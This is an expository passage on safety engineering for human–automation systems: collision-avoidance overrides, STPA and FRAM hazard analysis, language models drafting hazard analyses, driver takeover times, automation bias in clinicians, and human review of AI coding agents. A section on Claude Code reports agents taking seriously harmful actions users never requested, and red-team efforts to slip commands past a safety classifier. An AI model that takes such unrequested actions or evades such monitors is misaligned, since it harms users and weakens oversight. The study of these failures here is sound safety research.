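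Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The totals may come from different dates. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one survivor, a trainee who had passed out under high g-forces. This save is strong evidence for the system because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but that figure needs more support than a list of saves, which leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

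Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to two more types of aircraft. Older aircraft can be difficult to convert. Taiwan's older F-16s, for example, have analogue flight controls and need a special computer to work with the system, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*.

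Taiwan lost an F-16 without Auto-GCAS in January 2026. The pilot had reported a mission computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or determine his altitude. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor said that Auto-GCAS takes data from the same computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. If so, a single fault could deprive the pilot of flight information and also disable the system meant to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

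### When overriding people causes harm

A monitor that can take control from a person can do so at the wrong time. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software acting on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. A monitor may also apply its rule correctly but lack information that the operator has. For example, a driver might have to break a lane-keeping rule to avoid a pile-up.

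Whether a monitor makes a system safer overall therefore depends on two quantities:

crashes prevented = (dangers the operator would miss × share the monitor recovers) − (false activations × chance that each causes a crash)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators would miss ten dangers in a million hours and the monitor recovers from nine of them. If the monitor also activates wrongly 100 times and 1% of these activations cause a crash, it prevents a net eight crashes. If 10% do, it causes one more crash than it prevents. The number of saves is nine in both cases. The published totals for Auto-GCAS similarly count saves but not crashes caused by false activations, although the system probably has fewer false activations because it takes control late.

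Even a correct override can confuse people. Rolland, the motorised wheelchair, sometimes braked for obstacles that its user could not see. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, note that people usually prefer to keep as much control as possible, and that switching control to the automation can make them less satisfied. They propose blending the person's commands with the automation's. In one example, a wheelchair user heading for an exit may cross the path of a robot vacuum cleaner. Their method looks for the smallest change to the user's behaviour that meets the safety requirement.

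Carelessly blending the operator's command with the automation's could be worse than following either one alone. If the operator steers left around an obstacle and the automation steers right, the averaged command leads straight into it. Cubuktepe and colleagues instead mix the probabilities of different actions and check the combined behaviour against the safety requirement.

But this check needs a model of what the person will do, learned from people using a simulator. The guarantee for blending may therefore fail for someone who behaves differently, as with the learned driver. An override avoids that assumption by briefly taking all control from the person, so its safety depends on the monitor being right when it intervenes.

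## Hazard analysis by experts

In a hazard analysis, people who know the system, usually engineers, operators and safety specialists, follow a set procedure to look for ways it could cause harm. Runtime monitors, model checkers and error probabilities all depend on finding these dangers first. A monitor protects only against dangers that its designers thought of, and someone has to name a danger before anyone can search for it or estimate how often it occurs.

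The older procedures look for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system, how each part can fail and what would result. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that these methods miss accidents in which nothing fails. One of their examples is a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers would work and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

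### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for commands that could cause harm and then ask why a person or a machine might give them.

The example below is a car that steers itself on highways until it needs the driver to take over. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied STPA to a generic Level 3 car of this kind for the US road safety regulator. The example simplifies their analysis and includes some invented details.

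A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Here the hazard is that the car leaves its lane unintentionally. Driver distraction is a possible cause of this hazard, and analysts who start with causes can easily overlook others. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

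The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. In a car with automated steering, the driver switches the automation on and off, the automation steers the car, and the driver can also turn the wheel directly. The driver gets feedback from the display, the alerts, the feel of the wheel and the view of the road. Just drawing the diagram can reveal a flaw, such as someone having to make a decision without the necessary information.

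The diagram is harder to draw when the driver and the automation steer at the same time, as with lane-keeping assistance that nudges the wheel. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (Monkhouse and Ward, 2024) argues that analysts then need to model the driver differently, because the driver and the automation share both supervision and moment-to-moment control.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts go through each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities:

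| Type | The car's takeover request | The driver's steering |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The lane markings end and the car does not ask the driver to take over | The car has stopped steering in a bend and the driver does not steer |
| Wrongly given | The car hands over in a situation the driver cannot handle | The driver pulls the wheel towards a lane that another car occupies |
| Wrong time | The car waits for the markings to reappear and asks too late | The driver starts steering when the car is already leaving its lane |
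| Wrong duration | The alert stops before the driver has responded | The driver lets go of the wheel before the bend ends |

Each entry includes the circumstances that make the action unsafe, since no engineer would include a command that was always dangerous. Becker and colleagues worked these out systematically. For the takeover request, they combined three driver states (attentive, inattentive or unknown) with three states of the car (at, approaching or well within the limits of what it could handle). They applied six prompts, instead of the usual four, to each of the nine combinations, so this one command required 54 checks.

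The analysts then turn each unsafe action into a requirement, such as "the driver must steer as soon as the car stops steering". Engineers can program software to meet a requirement, but a driver may not follow one. The design has to make the right action likely, so the analysts need to know why a driver might do something else.

**Causal scenarios.** Suppose the car has stopped steering in a bend and the driver does nothing. The analysts ask what belief could make this seem right to the driver, and the obvious answer is that the car is still steering. They then look for feedback problems that could cause this belief. The display may wrongly show that the automation is on. The driver may hear the takeover alert but mistake it for a navigation prompt. The alert may arrive late, or the designers may not have provided one for this situation. Each problem needs a different fix. Retraining the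 driver, for example, would not correct a faulty display.

A driver's correct action can also have no effect. In one of Becker and colleagues' scenarios, the driver deliberately turns the wheel, but the software mistakes this for accidental contact and ignores it.

### From beliefs to tests

Engineers can also use causal scenarios to decide what to test. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* applies them to a prototype self-driving car with a safety driver on board. In one scenario, the car is travelling at 50 mph, 50 metres from a sign that lowers the limit to 30. The automation is off, but the driver does not brake because the display shows it as on. To test this, engineers would light the indicator while the automation was off and see whether the driver was fooled.

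The researchers generated 635 test scenarios in this way, including 276 about the brake pedal and 124 about the steering wheel. The tests are more useful than ordinary miles on a clear road because each one targets a specific miscommunication between the driver and the car. But the paper does not report how drivers performed in them. The pass criteria are also demanding, since they require the driver not to believe a display that is wrong. A driver with no other source of information has little reason to doubt the display, so a failure may be due more to the design than to the driver.

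An analysis can also identify a danger without describing it precisely enough to prevent it. Becker and colleagues' 2020 list includes the possibility that the driver monitoring system misjudges the driver's attention. This happened in San Antonio, but preventing it would have required someone to ask the more specific question of whether a brief glance should reset the timer.

### Including the organisation

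The control structure can extend above the driver to the manufacturer and the regulator. Managers also give commands when they set priorities, write procedures and decide where customers may use a feature. The feedback they receive includes complaints, repair records and crash reports. Analysts can ask the same four questions about these commands. For example, a manufacturer might not warn drivers that its cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed, even though it knows about the problem. The analysts would then ask what the managers thought drivers understood about the system, and what information they based this on.

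Leveson and Thomas stress that a line in the diagram that represents a command does not mean that anyone obeys it. A company can ignore a regulator's rule, and operators can have good reason to break a company's procedure.

Organisations also change over time. Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, argues that pressure for performance and efficiency pushes a system towards higher risk unless its designers plan for this. She lists delayed feedback, unclear roles and optimistic judgements of uncertain risks among the contributing factors. If a risky decision has not led to an accident, a company may come to see it as safe. An analysis from the design stage can therefore become outdated even if the equipment stays the same.

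### FRAM

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is the main alternative to STPA for systems like these. It starts from the observation that people constantly adjust how they work. These adjustments usually help, but several small ones can combine to cause an accident.

Analysts first list the functions that the work requires, such as "monitor the road" or "request a takeover". They describe each function by six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what controls it, and its timing. Two functions are linked if the output of one is an aspect of the other. The analysts then describe how each function varies in everyday use, usually by interviewing or observing the people who do the work, and look for ways the variations could reinforce each other.

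Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car normally requests a takeover ten seconds before it needs the driver, and that drivers normally take five seconds to respond. Faded lane markings sometimes delay the request by three seconds, and a driver who is reading sometimes takes eight seconds to respond. The driver can cope with either delay alone, but if both happen together, the driver responds a second too late, even though neither the car nor the driver has failed in the usual sense.

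An STPA analyst could find the same problem under "takeover request too late", but would need to think of the slow driver when deciding what counts as late. Analysts using FRAM are less likely to overlook such ordinary variation. With STPA, they can more easily turn a finding into a requirement, because each unsafe action is already a description of what must not happen. FRAM is therefore probably better for understanding how people do a job today, and STPA for specifying a new system.

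The methods also reflect a disagreement about safety, which Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina describe in *Technical Report on Risk Assessment of Safety-critical Socio-technical Systems*. Hollnagel wants safety work to make as many things as possible go right. Leveson thinks this approach concentrates on people and neglects design, and wants engineers to control hazards by enforcing constraints on the whole system. In practice, an analyst can study normal work first and then apply STPA to the findings.

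### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has done better than older methods, including FMEA and fault trees, in every comparison. They say it found all the causes the other methods found and many more, often involving software, in much less time. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause.

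Leveson created the theory behind STPA, and the handbook supports this claim by citing presentations at STPA workshops. It does not say how many analysts took part or how many hazards each method found. A longer list is also not necessarily better, because some of the extra scenarios may be trivial or impossible.

Blind tests are more convincing. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mentions one in which the Electric Power Research Institute tried several methods on a nuclear plant's coolant injection system to see which could identify an accident. The test has a known right answer, so producing a long list of scenarios is not enough to succeed. But a single accident is a small sample, and a method that produces 500 scenarios is more likely to include the right one than one that produces 50.

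Testing repeatability would require several teams to analyse the same system separately with each method, as in the American study of human reliability analysis. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence from 3,000 hazard analysis cases in the car industry. Two safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries. However, they had trained together and were reviewing finished work, and every case involved the same malfunction. Teams producing their own analyses would probably agree less.

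Even counting agreements is difficult. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA and compares the results, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* An early version reported 100% disagreement when models used different names for the same controllers. Matching words worked better, but for most kinds of item its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of software that compared meanings.

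Researchers often propose new safety methods without validating them. Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina cite a review of ten years of articles in the journal *Safety Science*, which found that 63% of those proposing a new safety model did not validate it.

### Hazard analysis with language models

Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, so engineers have started using language models to draft it. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested on real analyses by engineers and researchers.

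Wu and colleagues ran a larger test, with less encouraging results. They gave nine models 1,000 of the car industry cases, in which a car unexpectedly accelerates or produces torque. The cases follow the industry's own procedure instead of STPA. The models had to describe the hazard and then rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine a risk class, from "QM", which requires no special safety measures, up to D, the strictest.

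| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the people at risk | Every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 when given examples |
| Describe how the hazard unfolds in this situation | The best score was 0.20 out of 1 |
| Assign the risk class | The best score was 0.26 out of 1, counting rare and common classes equally |
| Recognise that a risk needs safety measures | The models missed 15% of such cases, or 41% when told to write out their reasoning |

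Another language model scored the descriptions by comparing them with the experts' versions, and its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers in a sample of 180. Wu and colleagues call the models' descriptions plausible, but this is hard to reconcile with a best score of 0.20 for how the hazard unfolds. The models often left out details such as a curve or a slippery road.

Some of these omissions may be due to flaws in the evaluation. In one published example, the experts describe a downhill road and the model describes a straight one, but the scenario as printed mentions neither. The model seems to have invented the straight road, but it also lost credit for omitting the slope, which it may not have been given. Comparing a model with a single expert answer also penalises it for finding a valid hazard that the experts missed.

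The models were especially poor at rating controllability, or how well a driver could control the situation. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h and a vulnerable road user was crossing 33 metres ahead, about three seconds away. The experts thought the driver could probably avoid a collision and assigned class B, but the model rated the driver's control as low and assigned class D. That error would waste effort, but the opposite error could leave a dangerous fault without safety measures. A simple set of rules rated controllability better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Newer models may do better, but these results give engineers good reason to check every judgement about the driver themselves.

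Tetteh and colleagues deal with omissions by having ordinary software create a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This ensures that the model addresses every listed command, but not that its answers are right or that the list is complete. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Other checks flag safety standards that the model may have made up and requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

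### Criticisms and replies

A common criticism is that analysts cannot know when to stop. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that STPA has its own state explosion problem, so no team can list every unsafe action in advance. He gives the example of a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Changing a GPS unit's battery reset the unit, which replaced the target's coordinates with its own. An analyst could easily list "sends the wrong coordinates" as an unsafe action without thinking of a battery change.

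Leveson and Thomas reply that the four types of unsafe action are provably complete, and that analysts can keep the work manageable by starting with broad commands and adding detail later. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) also proposes a formal structure for causal scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. With these measures, analysts know when to stop filling in the table, but they can't show that they have thought of every circumstance or cause. Any gaps in their list will also be in a safety argument based on it. Harel proposes that the system keep checking, while in use, whether its parts are interpreting the situation consistently. This could catch some problems that analysts didn't anticipate, but his paper has no data on how well it works.

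Another criticism is that the results depend on the analyst. Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina cite a review that found this even for methods that consider the whole system. Defenders of STPA can answer that its structure limits the effect of analysts' mistakes. Every unsafe action is linked to a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer can follow the reasoning, and some early mistakes are found later. For example, an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will still consider what happens if it is missing or late. This helps with mistakes in the written analysis, but not with problems that none of the analysts knew about. A team that includes people who operate the system is more likely to know about such problems.

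Finally, STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that people and software do not fail at random, as worn parts do, and that probability estimates can be badly wrong. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. STPA instead assumes the worst case and looks for ways to prevent it.

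That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a team with 635 scenarios still has to decide which to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could cause, but that helps little when most of the scenarios could end in a fatal crash. Even rough error rates can help if they rank the scenarios correctly. Becker and colleagues used STPA to find the unsafe actions and assessed the risk of the resulting events separately, so engineers can revise a doubtful estimate without removing the danger from the list.

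## Experiments with human operators

Experts doing a hazard analysis can identify the risk that a driver might take over too late, or that a doctor might accept a wrong answer from software. To find out how often people do these things, researchers have them use the automation, make it fail and record what happens. Most of these experiments concern cars or medicine, but in 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a large one on AI agents.

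### How quickly drivers take back control

In a Level 3 car, the driver may be reading when the car asks them to take over. The takeover time is the time from the request, or from the event that calls for a response, to the driver's first steering or braking. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car hits something or reaches another limit of what it can handle.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the mean for a single experimental condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To see what causes the differences, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

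| Change in conditions | Effect on the mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver has a longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| The driver is holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| The driver has their eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| The driver has already taken over once in the experiment | 1.00 second faster |
| The request uses sound or vibration instead of only a visual message | 1.41 seconds faster |

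The rows on closed eyes and on sound or vibration rest on five or fewer studies each.

A faster takeover is not always a better one. Drivers who have more time tend to use it, for example to check the mirrors or adjust their position, and some studies found that drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

The mean is also a poor guide to the risk of a crash. Suppose that 99 drivers out of 100 take over in 2.5 seconds and the other takes 25. Their mean is 2.7 seconds, almost the same as in the pooled studies. If the car gives each driver eight seconds, one takeover in 100 fails. A better alert might make the 99 drivers half a second faster, which would lower the mean to 2.2 seconds but prevent no failures.

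Real takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for requests that were not urgent. Drivers who were busy with another task were slower and varied more. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton said designers need to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher mean usually had a wider spread, so the mean gives some information about slow drivers. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot establish a safe time budget.

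Small experiments can easily miss very slow drivers. Many of the pooled studies had about 20 participants. If one driver in 100 is very slow, a study of that size has only an 18% chance of including one. The slowest drivers may also be left out of the mean takeover time, because a participant who never responds has no time to record.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, concluded that giving drivers more time to take over helps up to a point, after which outcomes get worse. A driver who gets a request long before there is any visible reason for it may treat it as a false alarm. The review suggests that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. To do this, the car must recognise slow drivers in advance, but the Ford's monitor in San Antonio classed its driver as attentive seconds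 before the crash.

Nearly all the pooled studies used simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) instead collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partly automated cars on real roads, and examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation had switched off. In many of these takeovers, the drivers decided for themselves to step in, so there was no request from which to measure a response time.

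In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision was on average shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. An experiment that stops timing when the driver first touches the pedal can therefore miss the most dangerous moment. However, the recordings contain only takeovers that happened, so they provide no information about drivers who should have taken over but did not.

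### Whether people catch the machine's errors

A driver who receives a takeover request at least knows that something needs attention, whereas a doctor who gets a wrong answer from diagnostic software usually has no warning.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but lowered its accuracy with each set of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

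The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants gave the same wrong answer as the system about 42% of the time. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Requiring half of the participants to give their own answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last block, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Designers often recommend this requirement because a person who has already formed a view should be harder to sway. However, the group became less confident in their initial answers, even though these stayed about as accurate as before, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker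 and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

Experience gives some protection against wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and co-workers in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

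Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study is small, but it measures how often people miss the cancers that the AI misses, which matters most for joint failure.

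*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports that its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and co-workers, in which 223 dermatologists relied very little on AI advice and mostly trusted themselves. Dermatologists looking at skin images have a strong basis for their own opinion, which may explain the difference. A hospital can't assume that its staff will resemble either group.

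Training is not a proven remedy either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the problem. In a different experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general habit of taking advice when unsure.

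All these studies suggest the same weakness, but their percentages should not be used directly in a risk calculation. The suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent that asks before acting gives its user a chance to catch errors, but it may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a classifier would replace most of these requests for users on individual and team plans. The classifier blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

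Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through the session the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89% of the same ones. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

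The testers would have added little as a second check. Anthropic's figures imply that the testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89% to just under 90%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those commands. The commands that the automated check missed therefore seem to have been harder than average for people too, although the 5% estimate rests on very few catches.

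Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use of the product. This does not by itself show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. The 13.6% from the experiment is much stronger evidence, since every command in that calculation was dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, or perhaps only because plans more often need changing.

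The comparison warrants caution. Anthropic sells the product and designed the check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer with real files. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which made the testers' job easier. The detection rates also don't include how often each side blocked safe commands, and a check that blocks too many of them will lead users to switch it off.

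Results from real sessions show a similar pattern. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode, and people who choose different modes may give the agent different work.

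The automated check has been tested more severely than human reviewers have. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples designed to get past it, and improvements made during the work cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sensible, but the experiment gives little reason to expect much from such a review if it comes after 50 routine requests.

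Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should redesign the reviewer's job instead of accepting this kind of fatigue. They propose deliberate pauses at important points, interfaces that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing, and rotation so that nobody reviews for too long. They did not test these measures in a trial, and the failure of a similar idea with heart sounds suggests that designers should test each one before relying on it. Rotation looks the most promising for the approval task because detection fell steeply within a session.

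### Whether the pair does better than its parts

People may let many errors through and still improve the result overall. One standard for judging this is whether the person and the machine together do better than the person alone, and the other is whether they do better than either one alone.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and the combination did better in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

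The experiments they pooled are now several years old, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then, but later studies of decisions have found the same pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

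In the first block of the heart-sound task, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants using it only 81%, so they were overruling correct answers. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people who had not yet seen its advice. A good reviewer would follow the AI only when it is reliable, but that requires knowing when it is reliable.

A trial of breast screening in Sweden had a much more favourable result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women who were randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them detect suspicious findings.

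| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The higher detection rate was statistically significant. Sánchez adds that the AI procedure reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so the higher rate was not simply due to more human effort.

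Cancers found between screenings are important because they include ones that the readers missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range was from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did.

Multiplying the rates by the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 82 cancers found between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference of about 11. Screening itself detected about 75 more cancers in the AI group. If all of those extra cancers would soon have caused symptoms, the number found between screenings should have fallen much further. Some would probably have surfaced later, and some may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis,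 so nobody yet knows how much the extra detection helps patients.

The trial is nevertheless the strongest evidence here that a combination can work, because it tested the whole arrangement on real patients and followed them afterwards. Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, but no group had its mammograms read only by AI, so the trial does not show whether the combination did better than AI would have done alone.

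Sánchez suggests that AI helped radiologists but not the physicians with GPT-4 because the radiologists could check its advice more easily. A radiologist can look again at a marked area in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The Swedish system also determined which mammograms a second radiologist read, so some of the benefit may have come from better use of the radiologists' time rather than from their response to the AI's advice. If Sánchez is right, an AI agent's approval requests should each state one specific consequence that the user can check, such as which files a command will delete.

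### Whether people lose the skill to check

An experiment with experienced doctors measures skills that they mostly developed without AI. Bainbridge warned that such skills fade when automation takes over the work, and there is now some evidence of this in medicine.

Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and co-workers at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without the software by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres adopted the software and in 22.4% in the three months after. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

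The study was not randomised, and other changes could explain the fall. For example, once the software was available, doctors might have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for unassisted procedures. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have put in less effort after getting used to prompts, which would be easier to reverse.

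Even if the loss is real, the software may still be worth using. In two randomised trials, similar software raised the detection rate while it was on, by about 9 percentage points in one and about 14 in the other. If those gains held, most patients would benefit, but patients whose doctor had to work without the software would be worse off.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites studies of pilots dating from 2010 to 2016. Casner and co-workers found that airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did, so a long career may do little to offset a lack of recent practice.

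Some regulators require operators to practice. US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the relevant type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter and pass an operating test every year. Counting practice is easier than testing skill, but three routine landings are little evidence that a pilot can diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

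Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why better automation can leave an organisation less able to detect errors when the automation fails. When an automated checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their example, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while it works, compared with 86.8% for one with the weakest. But the first organisation stops all routine practice, so when its checker fails, its staff initially detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other organisation. These percentages depend on values Gan and Gan chose for the example, not on observations of real companies.

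A promise to retrain people after a failure does not close this gap, because training takes time. Suppose that an organisation loses 10% of its checking skill every month and new training takes four months to have any effect. If it needs 1 unit of skill throughout, it must have enough at the start to survive three monthly losses:

starting skill × 0.9³ ≥ 1

The starting level must therefore be at least 1.37, or 37% more than the organisation needs on the day the checker fails. To know whether it has that much, the organisation would have to test its staff regularly with the checker switched off, because results with the checker on would keep improving as the reserve shrank.

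### What experiments cannot show

Even large experiments provide little evidence about very rare failures. If each of the 4,556 people in the pooled driving studies had faced one takeover request and responded in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,500, at the 95% confidence limit. At that rate, 100,000 cars making ten requests a year each would have more than 600 failed takeovers annually. Staging more takeover requests per driver would produce more data, but the drivers would come to expect them.

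Most of these experiments also last for a single session. That is long enough to show participants becoming less careful over 50 approval requests, but not how they would behave after a year. They might keep getting worse or learn which requests deserve attention. The Polish study covers the three months before and the three months after the change, which is unusually long for this subject but still too short to tell whether detection recovers.

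Finally, people in experiments know that someone is watching. Anthropic's testers did not know what the researchers were measuring, but they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. They also knew that the project was not theirs, which could have made them less careful. Similarly, a driver in a simulator wants to do well in front of the experimenter but cannot be hurt in a crash. Researchers cannot tell from such an experiment alone which effect is stronger.

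## What operating records can prove

An operating record counts the harm that occurs in everyday use, per mile, per hour or per patient. It reflects the real machine, operators and conditions together, which no model or laboratory test does. But serious accidents are rare, so a record may contain none simply because it is too short.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet of cars has the same small chance p of causing a death in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

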